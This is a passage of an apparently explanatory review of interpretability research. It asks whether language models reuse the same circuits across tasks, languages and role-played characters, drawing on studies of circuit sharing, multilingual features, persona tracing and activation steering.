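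Saxe and colleagues tested whether networks had learned shared or separate pathways by leaving some routes out of training. Suppose a network has practised sending items from input domain 3 to several output domains, and from several other input domains to output domain 7, but never from 3 to 7. If all input domains lead to a common internal representation, the new route works immediately, as long as the right gates open. If each route has its own pathway, the network has no pathway for the new route. Networks with small and large starting weights all learned the trained routes perfectly, but only those with small starting weights also handled the untrained ones. In the networks with large starting weights, the same item produced a different internal pattern for each input domain.

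Whether a shared pathway formed also depended on how much the training data overlapped. With ten input and ten output domains, training reliably produced a shared pathway once it covered about 40% of the routes, so that each input domain was paired with about four output domains. Below that, a shared pathway had too little advantage over narrower ones.

The researchers then repeated the test with real images, making many versions of two image-recognition tasks by transforming the images and the correct answers, for example by rotating or permuting them. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used 100 input and 100 output transformations, giving 10,000 combinations. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they used 40 of each, giving 1,600. In both cases, once training covered about 40% of the combinations, the networks performed nearly as well on untrained combinations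 as on trained ones. Again, this happened only with small starting weights. The result therefore held on messier data, but these were still gated linear networks, so the test does not show that ordinary networks behave the same way.

Transformers show a similar dependence on starting weights. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to apply two operations in a row to a number x. The tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 stood for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. They gave the models correct answers for 14 of the 16 possible pairs. For the pair (3, 4), they deliberately taught x − 6 instead of the correct x − 10, and they left out (4, 3).

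Models with small starting weights output x − 10 for the missing pair, (4, 3). They had learned the four operations separately and combined them, and they applied the taught exception only to (3, 4). Models with larger starting weights output x − 6. They had learned ten separate mappings, treating pairs with the same two tokens as one, so the exception spread to (4, 3). With still larger starting weights, the models memorized individual examples and failed even on familiar pairs with new numbers. The contrast between small and large starting weights also appeared in a model with the GPT-2 architecture.

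Starting weights can also decide which of several equally good circuits a transformer learns. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examines a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Any two of the three heads could form an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token so that the model can copy the token that followed it. Which pair formed the circuit depended on the sizes of particular starting weights, including some outside that circuit, apparently because the growth of one circuit can hold back another.

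Large language models may not train in the rich regime. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how this depends on the rules developers use to adjust training settings for deeper models. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, and some rules first divide that output by L^α, where L is the number of layers. According to their theory, α = 1 is the only choice from 0.5 to 1 that keeps every layer out of the lazy regime as models get deeper. An earlier group had recommended α = 0.5, under which layers learn only features close to what a linear approximation would give. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) confirms this pattern for a newer training algorithm. With α = 0, which matches common set-ups that don't divide the output, training was not lazy but became unstable at great depth.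 How strongly training favours sharing in a particular model may therefore depend on choices its developers made for other reasons.

### When the network has to find its own gates

Saxe and colleagues specified in advance which gates open for each input, so their theory predicts which pathway comes to dominate when the gating is already fixed. In a language model, the persona signal would have to serve as the gate, and training would have to create that signal along with the rest of the network.

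Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, began to close this gap with small ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron is its own gate, because it outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. The researchers looked for the gated linear network that learns exactly as a given ReLU network does. In a warm-up task, they compared two candidates, one with two pathways and one with four. In every version of the task they tested, the ReLU network behaved like whichever candidate learned faster.

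Jarvis and colleagues' main task is closer to the situation of a model with several characters. The network received an item and a context and had to list the item's properties. Some properties were correct in every context, and others in only one. With three contexts, the trained network behaved as if it had four pathways. One was always on, and each of the other three was on in two of the three contexts. No neuron was specific to a single context. Jarvis and colleagues proved that this arrangement learns faster than any other available to a ReLU network with one hidden layer on this task. They also found it in a network with a second hidden layer, although the timing of learning varied more from run to run.

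The network could still give context-specific answers because each context had its own combination of active pathways. Each pathway contributed to some properties that were wrong for the current context, and the others cancelled these contributions. Sharing increased as the researchers added contexts. With C contexts, the network had one common pathway and C others, each active in all but one context.

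If a language model handled ten characters this way, switching off one of the partly shared pathways would affect nine of them and leave the tenth unchanged. An experimenter looking for parts that matter to only one character would find none, even though the ten characters gave different answers. This arrangement therefore differs from both a set of separate circuits and a common core with private additions. The theory assumes that the network has more neurons than the task needs, so a lack of space does not explain the sharing. But the method is informative only when a network reduces to a few pathways, and a language model might need so many that the description would be as complicated as the network itself.

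### Networks that learned addition twice

Earlier experiments seemed to show that networks share nothing between tasks. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) developed a way to find the weights responsible for a particular task. They trained a network normally, froze its weights, and then trained a mask, a list of yes-or-no choices about which weights to keep, on one of the network's tasks. Each weight kept added a penalty, so the mask removed the weights the task did not need. To find out whether a second task depended on the same weights, they inverted the mask, removing the weights the first task needed, and tested the network on the second task.

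In one experiment, neural networks learned to add two pairs of two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own input and output neurons. A feedforward network (a plain stack of layers) learned addition separately for each pair, although it could have used one adder for both, since the operation was the same and it processed the pairs in separate passes. Removing the weights needed for pair 1 reduced accuracy on that pair to 20%, while accuracy on pair 2 stayed at 94%. When the weights for pair 2 were removed instead, accuracy was 92% on pair 1 and 21% on pair 2. The separation was clearer in an LSTM, an older type of network that processes its input step by step. Removing its weights for pair 1 left accuracy at 2% on pair 1 and 100% on pair 2.

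The opposite experiment used the same input and output neurons for addition and multiplication, with an extra input to select between them. The two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on which neurons carried the inputs and outputs than on how similar the operations were.

They also trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels of the MNIST images in a different fixed order. A new first layer could unscramble the pixels, so the later layers could have served every task. After each task, the researchers froze the weights it used, and training on the next task selected from both the frozen weights and the free ones. The network reused little until a layer had no free weights left.

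This result is weaker evidence than it seems that only a lack of space makes networks share. The tasks came one after another, so no common pathway could learn from all of them at once and so learn faster than separate pathways. Sharing was also possible well before the network was full. When the researchers made each new mask more likely to start with weights already in use, the later layers shared substantially.

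They attributed the lack of sharing to the difficulty of learning to route. To use one adder for both pairs, the network has to convert both pairs to the same internal format and then send each sum to the right output. In an ordinary network, the weights that do this routing also transform the data, and nothing in training keeps the two jobs separate. Saxe and colleagues avoided the problem by specifying the gates, so their networks shared a pathway even though every domain had its own neurons.

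The number of tasks also differed greatly. By the race argument, a common adder for two equally frequent pairs gets only twice as much training as a dedicated one, compared with 100 times as much in the ten-domain example. So the two sets of results are compatible. Networks share a circuit when many tasks would train it and the routing is easy, as it is when the tasks have inputs and outputs in common.

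### Cloned languages and common tokens

Csordás and colleagues worked mostly with small networks of older types. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) later ran an experiment similar to double addition on transformer language models. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, they made a copy of English in which every token had a new number, so the two "languages" had identical grammar and meaning but no tokens in common. The models had 85 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, and most trained on 1.2 billion tokens. The table gives their perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better.

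| Training text | Perplexity in the first language | Perplexity in a second language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One language, all the text | 21.9 | – |
| One language, half the text | 25.3 | – |
| One language, a tenth of the text | 48.4 | – |
| Two clones, 50% each | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Two clones, 90% and 10% | 22.5 | 32.8 |
| Ten clones, 10% each | 35.5 | 35.7 |

With an even split, the model in effect learned English twice, and did slightly worse in each clone than a model trained only on that half of the text. With a 90/10 split, training on the common clone greatly improved the model's score in the rare one, which was 32.8 instead of the 48.4 it would have reached on the rare clone alone (lower is better). The researchers also compared the weight changes produced by equivalent sentences in the two clones. Their average similarity was 0.53 with the uneven split and 0.07 with the even one, where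 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Training on one clone therefore improved the other much more directly when one of them dominated.

Ten equally common clones also helped each other. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the model shared circuits because it had too little capacity for ten languages. The race could also explain this, since a common circuit would learn from ten languages at once instead of two. Their experiments with model size do not show which explanation is right. In the 90/10 case, the rare clone gained more in both a smaller and a larger model than in the standard one, and limited capacity could explain only the smaller model's result.

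Sharing was easier for real languages when they had tokens in common. In a model trained on 90% English and 10% French, perplexity in French fell from 31.9 with separate vocabularies to 29.0 when the model used the same tokens for word pieces that occur in both languages. A model trained only on the French text reached 34.1. Real languages differ in more than their tokens, though, and the researchers found no sign that an uneven split of the training data made the model represent English and French more similarly.

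Shared inputs and outputs do not guarantee a shared circuit either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) trained ten small transformers on two rules, with a single cue token indicating which one to apply. This simplified the choice between copying something from the text and recalling it from memory. Apart from the cue, the prompts for the two rules were identical. Seven of the models learned both rules, and six of those seven used separable routes for them. A single token can therefore be enough to send otherwise identical input down a different path when it indicates a different rule.

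Csordás and colleagues found separate weights even where the rules were the same. They trained a transformer and an LSTM to translate commands such as "jump twice" into moves, then trained masks to pick out the weights needed for sets of commands that left out certain combinations. These sets still contained examples of every rule, but the selected weights were not enough to translate the missing combinations, so both networks had apparently learned some combinations as special cases.

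### What the race implies for characters

A language model's characters share nearly everything that these experiments found to matter. They use the same vocabulary, so "36 + 59" enters the network as the same vectors whoever is speaking. Every layer works on the same running vector, the residual stream, and the same output layer produces every answer. A circuit that adds correctly for an accountant character therefore needs little extra routing to add for a schoolchild character. A character who writes in a code or a rare script shares fewer tokens with the others and would be a better candidate for circuits of its own.

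The race thus predicts that characters who need the same answer will mostly share a circuit. This is an inference by analogy, because none of these experiments involved characters, and the theory covers neither attention nor next-token prediction. The 40% figure should not be applied to language models either. Some form of the condition behind it probably does apply, which is that training has to cover enough combinations of characters and tasks. Some combinations are rare in text, such as a pirate filling in a tax return, but many texts show different people adding, arguing or making plans.

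A rare character should be especially unlikely to get its own circuit for something other characters also do. Suppose one in 10,000 of the sums in the training text comes from one character, who gets them right. A separate adder for that character would be trained only on those sums, while a shared adder would be trained on all of them. The shared adder would remove the model's error on the character's sums long before the separate one had developed. The 90/10 experiment with cloned languages also suggests this, since the model relied on what it had learned from the common clone to handle the rare one.

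The prediction changes if the character needs a different answer from the one the common circuit gives. The circuit then produces an error every time the character speaks, and training keeps changing the network until the error is corrected. For the schoolchild who forgets to carry the 1, a small addition to the shared circuit would be enough. The arithmetic models of Zhang and colleagues suggest that this can work, because with small starting weights they learned one exception without disrupting the operations it departed from. A character who follows a different rule, as in the experiment with the cue token, is more likely to get a separate pathway.

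Small additions also tend to form sooner because they need fewer new parts. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) trained small transformers on tasks that required several parts to work together before any of them was useful. A five-part circuit with two parts already in place took only 1.2 to 1.4 times as long to form as a three-part circuit built from scratch. Both were missing three parts, and the waiting time depended mainly on that number and much less on the size of the finished circuit. A villain's planner that reuses most of the common planner should therefore form much sooner than one that shares nothing with it.

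Timing also matters. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) follows two strategies in a two-layer transformer during training. The model received two labelled images and had to label a third. It could match the third image to one of the examples and copy that example's label, or it could use the label it had learned for that kind of image and look for it among the two labels given. The model first relied on matching and later switched to using learned labels. The second layer hardly changed during the switch, so the two strategies competed for the first layer while sharing the second.

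When the data allowed only the matching strategy, the model learned it very slowly, but it learned quickly if the researchers supplied the shared part, a second layer from a fully trained model. Once the remembering strategy had fully formed, the matching strategy never appeared, even with data that would normally have produced it. Dong found a similar effect in language models with up to 410 million parameters. If they trained too long on ordinary text before training on the data for a particular skill, they never learned it, although resetting some of their attention weights restored their ability to learn it.

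These findings weaken the case that the Assistant has its own planning circuit. Post-training may give the Assistant a lot of practice, but it starts after pre-training has built circuits that many characters use. Where those circuits work for the Assistant, little error remains to drive the formation of new ones. New circuits would be more likely for skills that pre-training did not supply, such as carrying out a software project over many hours. The race between pathways does not determine whether other characters could use such a circuit. That depends on whether its gate responds to the task or to the Assistant's persona, and if only the Assistant practises the skill, both kinds of gate fit the training data equally well.

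## Circuit reuse across tasks and languages, and the effect of model size

If training favours shared pathways, real language models should reuse circuits when different tasks require the same computation. Researchers have mostly tested this on pairs of tasks and pairs of languages, which are easier to match than characters.

### One circuit for names and colours

One of the best-studied circuits completes sentences about giving. If a text says that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, the model should name Matthew. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit for this task, called indirect object identification, in GPT-2 Small in 2022. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and asked whether the model also uses it for other tasks.

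The researchers used path patching. They ran the model on two prompts that differed only in who gives the ring, then copied one attention head's output from one run into the other while holding the later heads at their original values. If the model's preference between the two names shifted, that head directly affected the answer. They then searched for the heads that feed into it, and continued backwards through the network.

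The circuit has three steps. Some heads detect that a name, "Robert", has occurred twice. Inhibition heads turn this into a signal to ignore the repeated name. Mover heads attend to the names and, because of the signal, copy "Matthew" into the output.

The second task, Colored Objects, looks quite different. The prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the pencil's colour. Here too, heads detect a repeated word ("pencil") and mover heads copy the answer. Between these two steps, "content gatherer" heads direct the mover heads towards the right colour, instead of inhibition heads directing them away from the wrong ones.

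The name and colour circuits contain 32 heads in total and share 25 of them (78%). The name circuit also has three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which makes the model less likely to output the word it attends to. The colour circuit has three content gatherers instead. But in GPT-2 Small, the name circuit shares essentially no heads with a circuit for deciding which numbers are greater than a given one.

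GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

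This experiment is better evidence of reuse than the count of heads, because it shows the same heads affecting one another in the same way in both tasks. But the researchers told the model which colours were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have worked this out itself. The result also shows that a model can perform poorly because a good circuit receives poor input, which could also be true of a character who seems incompetent.

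### Shared heads and separate neurons

An attention head is a large unit that can do several jobs, so counting heads may exaggerate how much two tasks share. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks, both by whole components and by neurons. With one method of finding circuits, any two tasks in Google's Gemma 2 models had a component overlap of 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects contained the same components. The neuron overlap was at most 0.19 in every model, except between two closely related sets of exam questions, where it was 0.35 to 0.56.

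Ablation also reveals neurons that matter mainly for one task. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons of seven open models by their influence on seven tasks, including law, mathematics, medicine and translation. Switching off the top 0.5% of neurons for a task usually reduced accuracy on that task to almost zero. But in the two Qwen3 models, from Alibaba, it also ruined performance on nearly all the other tasks.

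Few of these neurons were influential in all seven tasks (316 of 5,529 in the smaller Qwen3 model). When the researchers left these shared neurons on and switched off the rest of one task's neurons, the damage was largely confined to that task. A small shared set can therefore make tasks look inseparable. Similarly, if switching off the villain's neurons disabled every character, that would not show that the villain had no neurons of its own.

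Some of the accuracy figures are hard to interpret. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 5% on the medical questions when unmodified and 23% with randomly chosen neurons switched off. The scores may partly reflect whether the model answered in the expected format.

Circuits vary even between versions of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares variants of a task that differ in complexity, syntax or subject. Circuits made up of the top 5% of connections had average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66, far above the overlap of about 0.026 expected between two random selections of that size. Because variants of one task can differ this much, an overlap of 0.5 between two characters' circuits would not be evidence that the characters have separate circuits. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*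 (2026) reports a similar degree of variation. Two styles of prompt for the same task shared 73% of the attention heads that represent the task.

### Circuits that vary with the prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). For each important attention head, they identified the signals from earlier components that made it attend where it did. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for identifying the indirect object fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the opening pair of names.

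The same head copied the name in both groups, but it relied on different signals. When the correct name came second, four earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the head relied on more general cues about parallel structure. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits fell into groups by exact wording instead. A fair comparison of two characters would therefore need the same wording for both, or differences in phrasing could be mistaken for differences between the characters.

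Circuit reuse can also depend on the order of the input. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M long strings of Bs and Cs and found the heads through which the number of Bs affected its choice between two answers. When they intervened on the same heads using strings in a different order, the results ranged from most of the effect being reproduced to a worse match than with no intervention.

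Some of the attention heads used for letter strings nevertheless helped with a task in ordinary language. Li and colleagues selected eight heads using only letter strings, then tested them on a task where the model had to judge which of two claims more reports supported. Switching off these heads reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for randomly chosen heads.

### Overlap and accuracy

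Circuit overlap may also help explain how well a model performs. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares how 13 models do arithmetic in numerals and in words. Each circuit consists of the top 1% of units, so the overlap expected by chance is about 0.005.

| Format | Typical accuracy | Average overlap with the numeral circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
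| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their numeral circuit tended to be more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, where it was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that models are more accurate with words when they can reuse their numeral circuit. But better training might increase both accuracy and overlap, without one causing the other.

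A more direct test is whether one task's circuit can perform another task, which *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) calls functional overlap. Researchers run the model on task A, leave only the connections in task B's circuit intact, and replace activity everywhere else with activity from a corrupted version of the prompt. If the model still solves task A, task B's circuit is enough for it, even if the circuits traced for the two tasks share few connections. The same test could show whether the circuit a model uses for addition when playing an accountant is enough for addition when it plays a schoolchild.

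### One content, many languages

Languages are the closest well-studied parallel to characters, because a model can express the same content in many languages. Researchers usually describe three stages of processing. Early layers handle the input language, for instance by assembling word pieces into words. Middle layers work with concepts largely common to all languages. Late layers turn the result into words of the required language.

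Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese and scored each feature by how evenly it was active across the five languages. If p is the share of a feature's activity that falls in a given language, the score is the sum of −p log p over all five languages, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

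In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. This happened whether English made up 20% or 90% of the training text. It also happened in a model trained without English, where the score peaked in layers 5 and 6, so the shared middle stage does not depend on English. Changing a few language features in the last layers switched the output to another language. A persona signal could work similarly if characters shared their reasoning and differed mainly in how they expressed it.

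Languages can also use the same components in different ways. Franco and colleagues traced indirect-object circuits in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits shared many components but often used different signals. They grouped first by word order, then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although this result rests on only six language pairs.

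Sharing also depends on whether two languages require the same operation. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how models make a verb agree with its subject, as in the Spanish "yo hablo" (I speak) and "tú hablas" (you speak), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*. They mapped which attention heads mattered for this agreement in each of 29 languages. Among languages that change the verb in this way, the maps had an average correlation of 0.59. The heads that two languages shared also attended to similar parts of the prompt in both.

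On a broader measure, these languages resembled one another much more than they resembled Chinese or Swedish, in which the verb stayed the same. English was closer to the first group when its verb needed a special form, as in "he speaks". *The Same but Different*, a case study of English and Chinese, also found evidence that models use the same circuit in both languages when the grammatical process is the same. If this carries over to characters, a model should reuse more circuitry between an accountant adding and a schoolchild adding than between an accountant adding and the same accountant telling a joke.

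The three-stage description does not fit every model. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) gave five models school mathematics problems in six languages. They described the activity in each layer with 128 active features at a time and counted how many of these features two languages shared on the same problem.

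| Model | Parameters | Layers measured | Features shared between languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 16–26 | 11.5% at the first layer measured, 62.4% at the last |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 21–34 | 15.5% at the first layer measured, 51.4% at the last |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 15–30 | 87–96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 11–27 | 4–6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 1–20 | 1–17% |

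In the Qwen models, sharing was highest near the output, although it should fall there according to the three-stage description. This may be partly because the measurements concentrated on text close to the answer. The most widely shared features there marked things such as the end of a sentence or the phrase that introduces the answer, so they are weak evidence that the arithmetic itself uses the same circuit.

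A feature that is active in two languages may do different things in each. To test this, Bogdanov and Huang replaced the values of shared features with the values those features had for the same problem in another language. In layer 15 of the Gemma model, 96.5% of the features were shared, yet the replacement changed the model's most likely next token in 63% of cases.

### Whether larger models share less

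Model size offers a test of the capacity argument, which predicts less sharing in larger networks. The results conflict.

Anthropic, summarizing the work by Lindsey and colleagues, reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, which is the opposite of what the capacity argument would lead us to expect. For example, when the model was asked the same question in different languages, the same concept of largeness became active, and the model then expressed it in the language of the question.

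Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found that larger models relied more on language-specific activity. They studied Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion. Their method, the logit lens, applies the network's final output step directly to an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. They gave the models multiple-choice questions in many languages and compared the probabilities, at each layer, of the answers in the question's language and in English.

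In the middle layers of the smaller models, the English wording was more probable, but in the largest Gemma model, the wording in the question's language was more probable from layer 22 onwards. Lim and colleagues argue that this is because models with more parameters can store and retrieve knowledge separately for each language.

They also added a vector that pushed the model's activity towards English. This improved the accuracy of small models but was less effective in larger ones, perhaps because those had less room for improvement. (Steering a model towards a persona need not depend on size in the same way.)

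Other comparisons show no clear effect of size. Gidi and colleagues tested several sizes within some model families, including five BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Similarity between languages rose with size in some families and levelled off or changed little in others. The two Qwen3 models that Bogdanov and Huang studied had similar patterns of sharing, although one was more than twice the size of the other.

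These studies measured different things, which could explain the disagreement. Suppose a model reads a French question whose answer is "grand", meaning "big". Suppose its activity in a middle layer is the sum of a concept direction, "big", with strength 1, and a language direction, "French", with strength s. Suppose also that the output step represents "grand" as "big" plus "French", and the English word as "big" plus "English". If the three directions are at right angles and each has length 1, "grand" scores 1 + s and the English word scores 1.

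The difference between the scores is s, which doesn't depend on the concept. If a larger model has a stronger language signal, the logit lens will make it look more language-specific than a smaller model, even if both share concepts across languages to the same degree.

Counting features can give the opposite result for the same model. Suppose a small model has 20 features active in both languages and 20 active in each language alone, for an overlap of 20/60, or 0.33. If a larger model has 60 shared features and still 20 for each language alone, the overlap rises to 60/100, or 0.6. If its language features were also stronger, the feature count could show more sharing while the logit lens showed less. Gidi and colleagues' measure might not change, since it records which attention heads matter for one grammatical task.

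Differences in training also complicate the comparison. Gidi and colleagues examined a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model at several points during pre-training and found that it tended to handle different languages more similarly as training went on, although its size stayed the same. If a larger model has also had more training, the training might explain why it shares more across languages. Anthropic's comparison is particularly hard to interpret because it involves only two models.

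These studies give little support to the capacity argument. Only Lim and colleagues found less sharing in larger models, and their measure is sensitive to the strength of the language signal. However, the largest open model studied had 32 billion parameters, so separate circuits could still appear in much larger ones.

### Where the parallel with languages fails

A question and its translation usually have the same correct answer, but two characters may need to answer the same question differently, as with the accountant's 95 and the schoolchild's 85. That difference can lead training to add something to the model for the schoolchild, and it is absent when the same sum appears in French.

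The studies also leave out most differences in competence. Gidi and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model chose the right verb form. Bogdanov and Huang kept only problems that a model had solved in all six languages, which left 60 of the 250 problems for the Llama model. Filtering this way would remove every sum that the schoolchild gets wrong on purpose. The results are therefore most relevant to comparisons between two characters who both answer correctly.

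In other respects, characters should share more circuitry than languages do. A model needs some separate processing to read and write different languages because much of their vocabulary and grammar differs, but it doesn't need this for two characters who both speak English. Many characters also appear in far less text than a major language, which makes separate circuits even less likely.

These experiments do not test characters with different goals. An English and a French version of a request normally have the same purpose, but a villain and a doctor may want opposite outcomes from the same situation. A shared planner would have to take the character's goal as an input and search for actions that serve it. The circuit for names and colours is a simple precedent, because its mover heads copy different words depending on the signals they receive. However, choosing a word to copy is much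 simpler than weighing the consequences of several actions, and a model might handle the two quite differently.

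## How an assigned character changes an answer inside the model

Studies of tasks and languages give only indirect evidence about characters. Some researchers study characters directly by assigning a model a persona in its instructions and tracing how that persona changes the answer.

### A preschool student and the square root of 27

In *Circuits Updates*, a monthly collection of early results from Anthropic's interpretability team, Kauvar (2025) describes giving Claude 3.5 Haiku the instruction "You are a preschool student. Answer directly." and asking for the square root of 27. The response was "I don't know! That sounds like a big math problem for grown-ups," followed by a suggestion to play with blocks instead. Without the instruction, or with one that described a graduate student, the model correctly simplified the root to 3√3. So it could solve the problem, but something about the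 preschool character stopped it from answering.

Kauvar looked for the cause with an attribution graph, the method from *Circuit Tracing*. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on it, the candidate next tokens, and "error nodes" for what the method doesn't capture. The number on each arrow between two features is the activity of the first multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second. The numbers on all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that input is high enough. A graph can have millions of arrows, so the software keeps only the most influential parts. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

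In the graph for the square root of 27, "preschool student" activated features for preschool-age children, even though the prompt didn't mention an age or the word "child". These features led to others for role-playing as a child, which made "I don't know" more active.

Along with the child features, a feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" contributed to the preschooler's "I don't know". This difficulty feature was also active for the graduate student, who answered anyway. It was not active for an easier problem, the square root of 25, which the preschooler did answer. When Kauvar activated it on that problem, the preschooler became more likely to refuse.

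Simple addition can reproduce this pattern. Suppose "I don't know" wins when its input is above 1, and the child features and the difficulty feature each contribute 0.6. (These numbers are invented, and in the real model the features shift probabilities.)

| Character and problem | Child features | Difficulty feature | Total | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preschool student, √27 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | "I don't know" |
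| Preschool student, √25 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | Answers |
| Graduate student, √27 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Answers |

Kauvar also tested whether a child feature could change the character without any instruction. The model normally replied that it was Claude, an AI, when asked its age. When Kauvar strongly activated a single child feature throughout the prompt, the model replied, "I'm 5 years old!" Changing a model's internal activity in this way is called steering.

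The example shows a persona signal suppressing an answer the model can give. It doesn't show that all characters do arithmetic the same way, because the graph traces what led to the words "I don't know", not the calculation of a square root. The model might have calculated 3√3 and then suppressed it, or never calculated it at all. The square root of 25 would be a better test of whether characters share circuits, since both characters answer it and a researcher could compare the circuits behind the two answers. The difficulty feature was active for both the preschooler and the graduate student, which is a small piece of evidence for shared circuits.

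Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the attention heads moved it. If a persona signal worked by redirecting attention, the graph would not show that step.

### Where the character enters the computation

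Activation patching can test attention layers as well. Poonia and Jain (2025) applied it mainly to Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*. They used MMLU, a set of 14,024 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and told the model to answer as one of 16 kinds of student, such as a "good student" or an "Asian student". The prompts for any two identities differed by a single token.

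The researchers selected questions that the model answered correctly as one identity and incorrectly as another. They copied one component's output from the correct run into the incorrect run and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. This is similar to path patching, except that they did not hold later components fixed. To avoid counting components that raise every option equally, they subtracted the average change across all four options. If the correct answer's score rises by 0.6 and the average rises by 0.1, the effect is 0.5.

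Across ten pairs of identities, MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had consistently large effects on the answer. The early MLP layers influenced the answer only through later layers. In the first MLP layer, patching just the position of the identity word had nearly as large an effect as patching every position. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLP layers turn the identity word into a richer description, which the middle attention layers use to influence the answer.

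The general route follows partly from the model's design. If two prompts differ in one token, the difference has to start at that token, and only attention can carry it to later positions. The experiment showed where the main steps happen, and the pattern was similar in the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama.

Poonia and Jain also patched individual attention heads in the 1B model and found eight with a large positive effect and four with a large negative one. Five heads in layers 9 to 13 attended more to the identity word when it named a race. Another head in layer 13 responded only to colour words, and one in layer 15 to positive and negative descriptions. When the researchers replaced the early MLP output for a racial or colour identity with the output for a positive or negative one, the heads that had focused on the identity word attended to it much less, which indicates that they were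 responding to the early layers' representation of the identity.

Some components thus specialise in particular kinds of identity, but their known role is to bring in information about the character, and the experiment doesn't show that they also answer the question. On average, negative descriptions lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 0.27 percentage points compared with positive ones. Many of the selected questions were probably close calls, where a small change in probability could change the answer. A small adjustment to a shared circuit explains this more easily than a separate, weaker circuit for bad students.

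*Steering at the Source* (2026) also finds that attention has an important role. It reports that the representation of a persona arises at a specific attention layer, and that intervening there greatly strengthens the persona. Steering usually changes the residual stream, which combines the output of all earlier layers. The paper suggests that this also amplifies unrelated information, which would explain why strong steering can make a model incoherent.

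*Tracing the Persona Circuit*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes three stages in role-playing. The model gathers clues about the requested character, combines them into a stable intention to play it, and turns that intention into words. In long conversations, models often drift back to the Assistant's usual style. The paper attributes this to a character signal that is still present but too weak to overcome the default. Strengthening the signal made characters more consistent and largely preserved the model's general reasoning ability.

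The last result suggests that a model can play a character more strongly without reasoning much worse, though this would also be possible if each character had its own reasoning circuits and they were all equally good.

### Adding a trait to a running model

Kauvar steered with a feature for a kind of speaker. Researchers can also steer with a "persona vector", a signal built for a chosen trait using a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector usually represents one trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic", whereas a character combines many.

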